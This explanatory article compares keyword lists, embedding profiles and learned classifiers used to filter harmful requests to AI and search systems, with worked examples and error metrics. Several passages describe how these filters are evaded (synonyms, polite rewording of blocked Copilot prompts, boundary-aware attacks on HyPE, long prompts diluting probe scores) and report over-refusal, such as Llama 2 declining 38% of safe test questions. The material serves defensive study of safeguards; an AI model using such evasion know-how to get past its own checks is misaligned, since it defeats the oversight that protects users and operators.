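# Filtering Harmful Requests to AI and Search Systems: Keyword Lists, Profiles and Learned Classifiers Compared

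## What request filters do and how their mistakes are counted

A request filter automatically checks what a person asks a search engine or an AI system and determines whether to flag it. Search engines use these filters to show a helpline to people who may be in crisis. AI developers use them to keep their models from helping with violence, weapons or computer break-ins. Both uses require inferring what a person wants from a few words, and sometimes from a record of the person's past activity.

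Harmless and harmful requests can use the same words. A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a running program, while someone who asks how to kill a person may be planning a murder. A filter based only on the word "kill" will either block both requests or let both through. The programmer's question is a look-alike request, meaning a harmless request that is close in words or topic to a harmful one. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built the *XSTest* test set around pairs like these two questions, writing 250 safe questions that use the vocabulary of dangerous ones and then editing them slightly to produce 200 unsafe counterparts.

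Better filters separate that pair easily, but harder cases raise the same problem. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested a model called Jev, which returns a probability that a request is harmful. Jev gave "What is suicide?" a score of 0.59, a question about choking an opponent in judo 0.88, and a question about shooting a local politician only 0.47. Any cut-off low enough to block the question about the politician also blocks the other two, so the operator has to choose which error to risk.

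*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tunes its cybersecurity filters to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, a band it calls a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch, expecting to frustrate some users but miss fewer harmful requests.

### Where a filter sits

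A search engine's filter checks the query and changes the results page. Google shows contact details for national hotlines when people search for information on suicide, sexual assault, substance abuse or domestic violence. People in crisis often use less obvious words, and in 2022 Google announced that it would use a language model, MUM, to recognise more of their searches.

In a chat service, the filter can screen each prompt before the model receives it. Anthropic's filters did this for Claude Fable 5, and flagged prompts never reached the model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 for this reason. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results, so text that the user never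 typed can trigger a flag.

Two other safeguards produce refusals that look much the same to the user. An output filter checks the model's answer and can stop it before or during delivery. The model can also decline on its own because its developer trained it to. OpenAI combines trained refusals with separate safety classifiers and later analysis of misuse. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes a classifier's refusal, which carries a special code, from the model's own, which arrives as ordinary text. The code does not show whether the request or the answer triggered the classifier, because a classifier's refusal can come before any output or partway through it, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains.

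This section covers only the filtering of requests, because including other safeguards would distort the count of a filter's mistakes. Cognetti and Krishnamachari placed the filter Jev in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and recorded whether the filter or the model stopped each prompt. Without a filter, the model answered 527 of 720 harmful prompts. When Jev blocked every prompt that scored 0.5 or more, it let 22 harmful prompts through, of which the model refused five and answered 17. Any response that was not a refusal counted as an answer, even if it was safe. In a hand-checked sample of 40 answers from the unfiltered model, six were safe.

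Checking the answer can reverse a decision about the request, for better or worse. In a variant of the same experiment, Jev checked the model's answer whenever the request had a middling score. The answer to "What is suicide?" scored 0.03 and reached the user, as it should have. A question about where to find people to shoot scored 0.78, but its answer scored 0.01 and also reached the user. The output check scores the model's answer, which can be harmless even when the request was not.

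A model's own refusals can show the same confusion over words. When Röttger and colleagues put their safe questions to Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, with its original standing instructions, it refused 38% of them outright. It refused 24 of the 25 questions that mentioned violence or crime in an openly safe setting, such as a video game. The researchers blamed "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. These figures measure the refusals of a 2023 model, not those of a separate filter, but the test has since become a common way to check filters.

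### What a service can do with a flag

The bluntest action is to block the request, so the user gets a refusal. Anthropic does this on its Fable models when someone tries to extract the model's hidden reasoning. For many other flags it uses a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead of the one the user chose. For example, a flagged virology question to Fable goes to Claude Opus 5, and the user sees a notice of the switch. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made the fallback visible for requests about developing advanced AI models only after researchers complained.

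A service can also warn the user or offer help. Google's hotline box leaves the search results in place. OpenAI announced messages that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to support in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026). A flag can also delay or stop a long task that a model is carrying out by itself. Before the general release of its Astra model, OpenAI warned that mistaken flags might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users might have to review the flagged action, while a task submitted through the programming interface would stop.

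Human review is slower and can lead to heavier consequences. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who read a flagged conversation in context, along with relevant patterns in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer investigation or close the account. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. A service can also record the flag and do nothing else. Microsoft's *Content filtering* lists an "annotate only" setting, open to approved customers, which labels the content without blocking it.

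The harm a mistake does depends on the action the filter takes. Showing a helpline to a student who doesn't need it takes up a little screen space, but wrongly banning someone can cut them off from a tool they use for work. An error rate that is tolerable for helplines may therefore be far too high for bans.

### How a filter reaches its decision

The oldest and simplest method is the keyword list, which flags any request that contains one of a stored set of words, phrases or text patterns. It is quick and its decisions are easy to trace, but it matches text without regard to meaning.

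This weakness is called the Scunthorpe problem, after an incident in April 1996. Doug Blackie, whose home town was Scunthorpe in northern England, tried to register with AOL, then a large internet provider. The registration program rejected the town's name because its second to fifth letters spell an obscenity. The RISKS Digest (1996) reported that Blackie discovered, after talking to AOL's staff in Dublin, that the program would accept "Sconthorpe", and that AOL announced it would use that spelling for the town. According to Tedium (2016), an AOL spokeswoman told the local newspaper that the company was working on a fix.

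AOL's filter checked a registration form for indecency rather than screening dangerous requests, but request filters can make the same error. Language Log's *Taboo toponymy* traces it to how automated searching matches text. A search can match whole words or any run of letters inside them, and the second is much riskier. Matching whole words would have let Scunthorpe through, but it would not help the programmer with the Python process, whose request contains the whole word "kill" in a harmless sense.

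A request profile is a stored description or example of a dangerous kind of request. The filter compares each new request with a database of profiles and flags the request if it is similar enough to one of them. It usually compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings are close together.

A learned classifier scores how likely a request is to be harmful. It may be a model trained on examples that people or other models have labelled, or a general language model that applies a written policy. Jev and Anthropic's filters are both learned classifiers.

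A user profile contains information about the person asking, such as past flags, age, verified profession and account history. Microsoft's abuse monitoring for its Azure OpenAI service, for instance, tracks how often and how severely a customer's prompts and the model's answers trigger the content filter.

"Profile-based" filtering can mean profiling either requests or users. A filter that profiles requests treats a question about malware the same way whoever sends it, while one that profiles users may allow the question from a verified security researcher and block it from a customer with repeated earlier flags. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes checks for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in early 2026, that restricted whole accounts. Account owners could regain access through a programme for trusted users. The company planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases.

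Services also combine methods. OpenAI lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching among its detection tools. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material.

Nearly all of these methods need a threshold, the score or count at which the filter acts, so a threshold rule is usually part of a filter rather than an alternative to one. Classifiers apply it to the harm score, request profiles to the degree of similarity, and user profiles often to the number of earlier flags. For keyword lists, it is usually a single match. Microsoft lets customers set the threshold. Its filter rates content as safe, low, medium or high severity, and customers can block everything from low upwards, everything from medium upwards, or only high, with separate settings for prompts and answers.

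### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

A filter can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Suppose that a service receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that its filter flags 125. The figures are invented:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

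The 20 harmful requests that got through are false negatives, or misses. The 45 harmless requests that the filter flagged are false positives, or false alarms.

Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful (80 of 125, or 64%). Coverage, which researchers usually call recall, is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%). This rate is easy to confuse with precision. The filter flags only 5% of harmless requests, yet 36% of its flags are wrong, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones nine to one. Overall accuracy is less useful than any of these measures. The filter classifies 935 of 1,000 requests correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would classify 900 correctly.

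Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If the operator lowers it, the filter might catch 95 of the harmful requests and flag 180 of the harmless ones. Coverage rises to 95%, the false-positive rate rises to 20%, and precision drops to about 35%. To reduce both errors at once, the filter has to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an attempt at this. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it so that ordinary health and educational questions could pass. The company checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and "dual-use" research, which could serve good or bad ends.

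In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment, Jev, at a threshold of 0.5, flagged 698 of the 720 harmful prompts and 24 of the 250 safe questions from XSTest. That gives a coverage of 97%, a false-positive rate of 9.6% and a precision of 97%. Precision would be lower on ordinary traffic, where the base rate (the share of all requests that are harmful) is far below the roughly three quarters in this test. Coverage also depends on the test prompts. Jev caught 517 of 520 prompts from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, but 181 of the 200 unsafe questions from XSTest.

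Filters differ in which kind of error they tend to make. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares 18 guard models (classifiers that screen the inputs and outputs of AI systems), found that Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's LlamaGuard-2 wrongly flagged safe content at a much higher rate than they missed unsafe content. Other guard models had the opposite problem. Arbiter, a newer guard model, wrongly flags 4.8% of the safe XSTest questions, according to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026). That is half of Jev's rate, but a low false-positive rate does not by itself make a filter better, because an operator can always lower it by raising the threshold and accepting more misses.

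All these measures describe a filter's performance on one set of requests in one wording. Brittleness is how far that performance falls when the wording or context changes but the harm sought does not. If someone rephrased the 100 harmful requests in the table without changing their aims, and the filter then flagged 50 instead of 80, its coverage would fall from 80% to 50%. Brittleness also affects harmless requests. If the 900 harmless users asked for the same things but wrote of "killing" programs and "shooting" photographs, and the filter flagged 180 of their requests instead of 45, its false-positive rate would rise from 5% to 20%.

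## How keyword lists and request profiles work

Keyword lists match a request's wording, and profile databases match its meaning. With either method, an operator can add or remove an entry without retraining a model.

### Keyword matching

A keyword filter usually starts by normalising the request, which means removing text differences that should not affect the decision. It may convert capitals to lower case, strip punctuation and replace accented or unusual characters with standard ones. In an example from *Denied words*, a help page for a commercial chatbot builder, a filter with "crypto" on its list treats "CRYPTO", "crypto!" and "crYpto." as the same word.

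Too much normalising also causes mistakes. Some filters delete spaces, because people may insert them between the letters of a banned word. Neighbouring words then run together, and "the club ombudsman" becomes "theclubombudsman", which contains "bomb".

The filter then splits the text into words, which is easy in English because spaces separate them. Chinese does not put spaces between words, so the filter has to either work out where each word begins and ends or search for the listed characters anywhere in the text.

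Next, the filter searches the text for its entries. With exact matching, a listed word has to appear whole, so "cryptography" and "encrypt" do not trigger the entry "crypto" in the chatbot builder's filter. But "kill", "kills", "killed" and "killing" each need an entry, unless the filter first reduces them to a common stem. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes an exact-match filter for Bedrock, Amazon's service for building on AI models. The filter checks prompts and answers, and customers can add up to 10,000 entries of up to three words each.

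A single entry can cover several forms of a word if it uses a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. The expression `kill(s|ed|ing)?` matches "kill", "kills", "killed" and "killing". A looser pattern that accepts any letters after "kill" would catch more variants but would also match Killarney, a town in Ireland.

Single words are often too ambiguous to act on, so many filters add rules about context. A combination rule flags a request only if two listed words appear together, perhaps within a few words of each other. A filter that looks for "shoot" alone would flag many harmless requests about photography. Requiring "school" nearby would flag far fewer of them, though it would still flag a request about how to shoot a school play. An exception list cancels a match in a setting that the operator knows to be harmless.

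The filter can also give each entry a weight, add up the weights of all the matches and act when the total reaches a threshold. If every entry has a weight of one, the total is the number of matches.

A small invented list shows how these parts fit together. "Kill" and "poison" carry two points each, and "untraceable", "boss", "neighbour" and "wife" carry one. An exception cancels "kill" if "process" appears within the next four words. The filter blocks any request that scores three or more, so it blocks "How do I poison my neighbour?". Three other requests produce these results:

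| Request | Matches | Points | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| My boss told me to KILL a frozen Python process. How? | boss (1); the exception cancels "kill" | 1 | Let through, correctly |
| Which untraceable poison does the wife use in the novel? | untraceable (1), poison (2), wife (1) | 4 | Blocked, wrongly |
| How can I make sure my neighbour never wakes up? | neighbour (1) | 1 | Let through, wrongly |

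The exception allows the programmer's request, which would otherwise score three. The novel reader's question scores four and "How do I poison my neighbour?" scores three, so any threshold high enough to allow the reader's question also allows the poisoner's. The operator could add an exception for "novel", but it would also allow a poisoner's request that mentioned a novel.

A keyword list fails in a different way on the question about the neighbour who never wakes up. The question contains none of the words that people associate with killing, so the list can catch it only if someone thinks of the phrase and the operator adds it.

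### Comparing a request with stored profiles

A profile database can catch such a request by its meaning. The operator runs each example or description through an embedding model and stores the embeddings. When a new request arrives, the same model embeds it, and the filter measures how close the new embedding is to the stored ones.

The usual measure is cosine similarity. If each embedding is an arrow that starts at zero, cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. For two embeddings *a* and *b* with *n* numbers each, the formula is:

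cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a database holds two examples of requests for help with a murder. "How do I poison my neighbour?" has the embedding (4, 3, 0), and "How do I strangle my boss?" has (3, 0, 4). Both have a length of 5. The request that the keyword list missed, "How can I make sure my neighbour never wakes up?", has the embedding (2, 2, 1) and a length of 3. Its similarity to the poisoning example is:

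(4×2 + 3×2 + 0×1) / (5 × 3) = 14 / 15 = 0.93

Its similarity to the strangling example is 10 / 15, or 0.67. A filter that compares each request with its nearest stored example uses the higher figure, so with a threshold of 0.9 it flags the request.

Alternatively, the filter can average the embeddings of a whole group of examples and compare the request with that average. This needs only one comparison per group, which saves time in a large database. The average of the two examples is (3.5, 1.5, 2). The two methods give different results, here with an invented embedding for the question about the novel:

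| Request | Embedding | Similarity to nearest example | Similarity to group average |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| How can I make sure my neighbour never wakes up? | (2, 2, 1) | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Which untraceable poison does the wife use in the novel? | (2, 2, −1) | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| How do I poison my neighbour? | (4, 3, 0) | 1.00 | 0.86 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the nearest-example method wrongly flags the novel reader, whose question is very close to the poisoning example. The average method lets the reader through, but it also lets through an exact copy of a request in the database, because the average of two different examples is not very close to either. Lowering the average method's threshold to 0.85 would solve this invented case. In a real database, groups with more varied examples need lower thresholds, because each example lies further from the average.

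The filter's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the embedding model. If the model places texts close together because they share a topic, it will place the novel reader's request near the poisoner's, whichever method the operator chooses.

### Stored concepts for image prompts

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem when they built *Latent Guard*, a filter for text-to-image generators. Its database stored harmful concepts, such as "murder", instead of whole requests. Two methods that compared prompts with these concepts through ordinary embeddings classified only about 63% of prompts correctly, even when the harmful prompts contained a listed concept by name. A plain keyword list classified 80.5% correctly. Guessing would have scored about 50%, since half of the prompts were harmless.

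The researchers attributed the weak results to the other words in the prompt. An embedding represents the whole text, and in "a man gets murdered" only the last word relates to murder. They added a small trainable layer that gives more weight to the words related to the concept being compared. Latent Guard produces a separate embedding of the prompt for each concept in its database.

A language model wrote the training prompts for this layer, first harmful prompts about each concept and then a harmless twin of each prompt with the concept removed. For example, the twin of "a man gets murdered" was "a man gets kissed". Training moved the harmful prompt's embedding towards the concept's and the twin's away from it. On prompts that used synonyms, the full system ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 91% of the time, compared with 61% for a version trained without the twins.

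Once trained, Latent Guard calculates the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the prompt and every stored concept. It blocks the prompt if any distance is below a threshold and otherwise lets it through.

When the researchers replaced the listed concepts with synonyms, the keyword list's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 54.9%, hardly better than guessing, while Latent Guard's fell only from 86.8% to 82.8%. Latent Guard checked a prompt against 578 concepts in about a millisecond, compared with 383 milliseconds for a language model asked to classify prompts directly.

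Latent Guard also worked with concepts that were not in its training data. With a database of 145 new concepts, its accuracy was 86.7% when the harmful prompts named the concept and 82.4% when they used a synonym. The keyword list was slightly more accurate when the prompts used the listed words, at 89.5%, but its accuracy fell to 48.2% with synonyms.

Profiles still have to cover the right dangers. On a public collection of prompts from another research group, Latent Guard classified 79.4% correctly with its full database, 60.0% with half of it and 54.8% with a tenth. The system could recognise new wordings of a stored concept, but it had no entry to compare with a danger missing from the database.

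*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) profiles harmless prompts instead of listing dangers. Its filter, HyPE, learns which region of the embedding space harmless prompts occupy and flags anything outside it. The embeddings lie in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits hierarchies because the room grows very quickly with distance from the centre. Harmless prompts cluster near the centre, and harmful ones lie further out. HyPE learns a single number, the radius of the harmless region, which training makes as small as possible while keeping most of the harmless examples inside.

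In their tests, HyPE did much better than Latent Guard. On ViSU, a dataset that pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones of closely related meaning, HyPE's precision and coverage were both 98%, against 79% and 52% for Latent Guard. HyPE wrongly flagged about 1% of a set of ordinary image captions, compared with 16% for Latent Guard.

The ViSU test favoured HyPE, however, because HyPE's harmless training prompts also came from that dataset. On another dataset, SneakyPrompt, HyPE's precision dropped to 68%, compared with 91% for Latent Guard, but HyPE caught 93% of the harmful prompts and Latent Guard only 41%. On a third dataset, which contained only harmful prompts, HyPE caught 66% and Latent Guard 35%. HyPE also relies on an embedding model that other researchers had already trained on pairs of safe and unsafe images and captions, so the complete system did not learn from harmless material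 alone.

Maljkovic and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew exactly where HyPE's boundary was. As the attacker put more effort into staying inside it, HyPE's coverage fell from 99% to 12%. The prompts that escaped had lost much of their harmful content, which the researchers took as a sign that evading the filter forces attackers to weaken their prompts.

### The case for keyword lists

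Keyword lists cope badly with synonyms, but services still use them, and defenders' first argument is that they are cheap to run. An ordinary processor can check a request against thousands of words in a tiny fraction of a second, and a phone can do it without an internet connection. A company that receives millions of requests a day can check all of them this way and save its expensive filters for harder decisions.

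Lists are also easy to inspect and correct. When a list blocks a request, the operator can see which entry matched, whereas a classifier's score often comes without an explanation. Deleting a bad entry takes minutes and affects only requests that contain it, while retraining a classifier takes longer and may change its decisions on unrelated requests. Adding an entry is just as quick, which helps when a new danger appears, such as a new drug with a slang name.

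Keyword lists suit cases where the operator wants to block a word itself. AWS suggests using its word filters for profanity and the names of competitors and their products. Microsoft considers its AI classifiers sufficient for most content moderation and offers blocklists for terms that matter to a particular customer. A shop that wants to stop its chatbot from discussing a rival gains little from a model that takes context into account.

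Lists also suit regulators, because an inspector can ask to see one, count its entries and check when the company last updated it. China has included keyword lists in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Its main text requires providers to check what users enter with "keywords, classification models, and other means". Providers must also announce that they will suspend service to people who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" material, so the decision depends partly on the user's record. For models that run on the user's device, the standard calls for keyword libraries or similar technology to check the output, with regular updates whenever the device is online.

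According to an appendix, the library should contain at least 10,000 keywords and cover 17 kinds of risk, and the provider should update it at least once a week. Eight of the risks are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion of state power, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information, and each needs at least 200 keywords. The other nine are forms of discrimination and need at least 100 each. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the provider decides how to distribute the remaining 7,500.

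The appendix is labelled "for reference", so its figures are less binding than the requirement to use keywords. A 2024 predecessor, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gave the keyword library its own heading among the requirements. CSET (2025) finds it unclear how far Chinese companies will follow such standards as they rush to develop new models.

The number of keywords in a list doesn't measure its precision or coverage. A list of 10,000 common words would meet the size requirement and block almost every request. The standard covers accuracy separately, with tests of how the model responds to questions. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and at most 5% of those it ought to answer. For a filter, these two rates would be called coverage and the false-positive rate.

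Assessors draw at least 300 questions of each kind from banks of at least 500. The questions the model should answer cover China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and similar subjects, so a provider cannot pass by training its model to refuse every sensitive topic. But because the test measures the model's refusals, a provider could meet both limits with a very inaccurate keyword library.

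### The "David Mayer" and Copilot incidents

Two incidents in 2024 show how word-based blocking can go wrong in widely used products. In late November, users found that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the chat ended immediately if a prompt contained the name in any context. A teacher asking for help sorting a class list would have got an error message if a pupil had that name.

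Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the failure to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user. This filter used the same kind of matching as a request filter, but applied it to output. It did not affect developers using OpenAI's models through the API. Ars Technica listed five other names that had the same effect, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. Hood had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, and OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements.

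Ars Technica inferred that the other names were probably there because of similar complaints. Techdirt dismissed this as speculation in *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. It argued that blocking names may be the cheapest way for an AI company to avoid minor legal threats, but does not scale. Each new complaint adds an entry that affects everyone who shares the name.

OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. According to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), the tool had marked the name for privacy protection. The company removed the block by 3 December, about a week after the first discussion on Reddit. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* noted that several other names still caused an error, which OpenAI did not explain.

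The quick repair supports the claim that lists are easy to correct. But only the company could easily inspect the list, since users had to discover the blocked names by trial and error. Outsiders who knew a blocked name could also exploit the filter. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed that an image containing the name in barely legible text could halt a chat, and the user might never learn why.

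The New York Times also reported that exact matching had harmed a man named David Mayer long before ChatGPT existed. Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester, had the same name as a Chechen rebel's alias on a terrorism watch list. His family said the coincidence disrupted travel plans, froze payments and blocked academic correspondence until he died in 2023. OpenAI would not say whether the case was connected to ChatGPT's block.

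Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, tested the company's Copilot image generator in his spare time and found that it produced violent and sexual pictures, some of them in response to prompts about abortion rights. He reported this internally in December 2023. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* reported on 7 March 2024 that he had since taken the complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. By 8 March, Microsoft had blocked the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis.

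None of these phrases is harmful, but the model made harmful pictures from them. Blocking the phrases stopped those pictures without changing the model, but it also blocked ordinary requests. In *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing*, Windows Central asked Copilot for images of "a pro choice person" and "a pro life person". Both times, Copilot replied that some words "may be automatically blocked" and that this could happen to safe content by mistake.

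Microsoft did not describe the mechanism, but the reference to words suggests a keyword list. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* (2024) reported that the misspelling "pro choce" was also blocked. A filter that matched only the correct spelling would have missed it, so either someone had added the misspelling or the filter allowed small spelling differences.

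The blocks did not prevent users from generating violent pictures in other ways. Journalists at CNBC could still generate images of car crashes with pools of blood and mutilated faces. Windows Central's reporter found that Copilot refused a two-word prompt about a car accident but produced several images when he put the same words in a polite question.

Microsoft said it was continuously monitoring the system, making adjustments and adding controls. It also added a warning to Copilot that further violations might lead to automatic suspension, with a request that users report mistakes. A person who typed "pro life" for an innocent reason therefore risked being suspended from Copilot as well as being refused an image.

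## How learned classifiers work

An operator chooses the words in a keyword list and any points assigned to them. A learned classifier learns its equivalent of those points from labelled examples. The classifiers that need the least computing power are little more than tables of word weights, while those that need the most are large language models that use a written policy to classify requests.

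### Learned word weights

The cheapest design looks at which words a request contains and ignores their order, so researchers call it a "bag of words". Each word has a weight, which is positive if the word points towards harm and negative if it points away. The filter adds up the weights of all the words in the request, plus a fixed number called the bias, to get a total *z*. It then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

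score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A total of zero gives a score of 0.5, and higher totals give scores closer to 1. The operator sets a threshold on this score.

Suppose that training has produced a bias of −2 and the following weights: "poison" 2.5, "kill" 2, "untraceable" 1.5, "neighbour" 1, "boss" and "wife" 0.5, "process" −1, "Python" −3 and "novel" −3. Every other word has a weight of zero. The requests from the keyword example then score as follows:

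| Request | Sum | Total | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| How do I poison my neighbour? | −2 + 2.5 + 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Which untraceable poison does the wife use in the novel? | −2 + 1.5 + 2.5 + 0.5 − 3 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| How can I make sure my neighbour never wakes up? | −2 + 1 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| My boss told me to KILL a frozen Python process. How? | −2 + 0.5 + 2 − 3 − 1 | −3.5 | 0.03 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks the poisoner's request and allows the programmer's and the novel reader's. It still misses the request about the neighbour who never wakes up. A threshold of 0.25 would catch that request but also block the novel reader's.

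This is a weighted keyword list whose weights come from data. Training can give a weight to every word in the examples, so the list also includes words that count in a request's favour. These negative weights act as exceptions and leave the same loophole. If the poisoner's question also mentioned a novel, its total would drop to −1.5 and its score to 0.18.

Training usually starts with every weight at zero. The program scores a labelled example, subtracts the score from the correct label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and multiplies the difference by a small step size. It adds the result to the weight of each word in the example. The novel reader's question scores 0.38 and should score 0, so with a step size of 0.1, the weight of each of its words falls by 0.038. "Poison" goes from 2.5 to 2.462 and "novel" from −3 to −3.038. The program makes many thousands of these corrections to reach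 the final weights.

A classifier that weights individual words ignores their order. Whatever the weights, it gives the same score to "How do I kill the weeds but not the dog?" and "How do I kill the dog but not the weeds?" because they contain exactly the same words. Weighting short phrases such as "kill the dog" would separate the two questions, but there are far more phrases than words, and most are too rare to learn from.

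A bag-of-words model, which only counts words, can still do well in tests. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examined seven public benchmarks that test whether detectors can apply written rules. On four of them, a bag-of-words model did so well without being given the rules that the researchers considered those benchmarks useless for this purpose. A high score on such a test doesn't show that a classifier that needs more computing power uses anything beyond vocabulary.

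### Probes

A probe uses the same kind of sum but replaces the word counts with numbers from inside the language model it protects. As the model reads a request, each of its layers computes a new long list of numbers, called activations, to represent each token (a word or part of a word). The activations at a token also reflect the text before it, so the word "dog" produces different numbers in the two questions about weeds.

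Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest one scores every token in a prompt and averages the results:

*z* = *b* + (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) / *n*

Here *x*₁ is the list of activations at the first token, *w* is a list of learned weights of the same length, *w*·*x*₁ is the sum of their products, *n* is the number of tokens and *b* is the bias. The probe converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the same formula as the bag of words. Training on labelled prompts adjusts only *w* and *b*, not Gemini.

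Averaging works badly on long prompts. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token prompt form a harmful request and score 5 each, while the other 990 score −1, the average is −0.94 and the prompt looks harmless. In the researchers' tests, the averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks placed in very long prompts. Their preferred probe slides a ten-token window along the text, takes a weighted average inside each window and uses the highest result, which in this example is 5. It missed 3% of the same attacks. But using the highest score can cause false alarms, because a longer text is more likely to contain a stray high value. One probe that relied on single highest-scoring tokens wrongly flagged 82% of very long harmless prompts.

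The researchers chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question 2. They therefore accepted some false alarms on security professionals' harmless requests that resembled attacks, so that the filter would rarely disturb other users.

Probes need little extra computation because the main model already calculates the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, would need about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters (learned numbers) would need about eight billion calculations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

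However, only people with access to the main model's internals can use a probe, and they must train a new probe for each new main model. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), checking every token is practical only if the probe is built into the software that runs the model.

### Fine-tuned language models

The next design is a separate language model, usually much smaller than the one it protects. Its input is the text of the request, sometimes with the earlier conversation. The model has already learned much about language from general text, and the developer fine-tunes it by continuing its training on labelled requests. Because fine-tuning can adjust the whole model, rather than one set of weights on top of it, the classifier can learn more complicated distinctions than a linear probe.

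Developers commonly get a score from the model in one of two ways. They can ask the model whether the text is harmful and use the probability it assigns to the answer "harmful", or they can add a new output layer that produces a number directly. The operator then sets a threshold on the score.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the question format worked better, perhaps because it resembles the word prediction the model originally learned. They also got better results by starting from a model without chat training. A chat model already has broad refusal habits, such as treating any discussion of explosives as harmful, and these can conflict with a narrower definition of harm.

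OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier never sees the policy that people used to label its training examples. It has to infer the policy from what the harmful examples have in common and how they differ from the harmless ones. If every harmful example about poison mentions a neighbour, the classifier may learn to treat mentions of neighbours as a sign of harm, even though the policy doesn't mention them.

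### Models that read a written policy

The most compute-intensive design gives a large language model both the request and a written policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models work this way and return a verdict with their reasoning. They are based on an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. A company can use the models with its own policy without collecting labelled examples.

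The larger version has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. It also has to process the policy and generate its reasoning, so a decision takes longer. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every request with a filter as large as the model it protects can roughly double the cost of the service.

Models of this kind usually return a verdict instead of a score, so there is no numerical threshold to adjust. An operator who wants a stricter filter has to rewrite the policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) therefore leaves it to the operator to write the definitions and thresholds.

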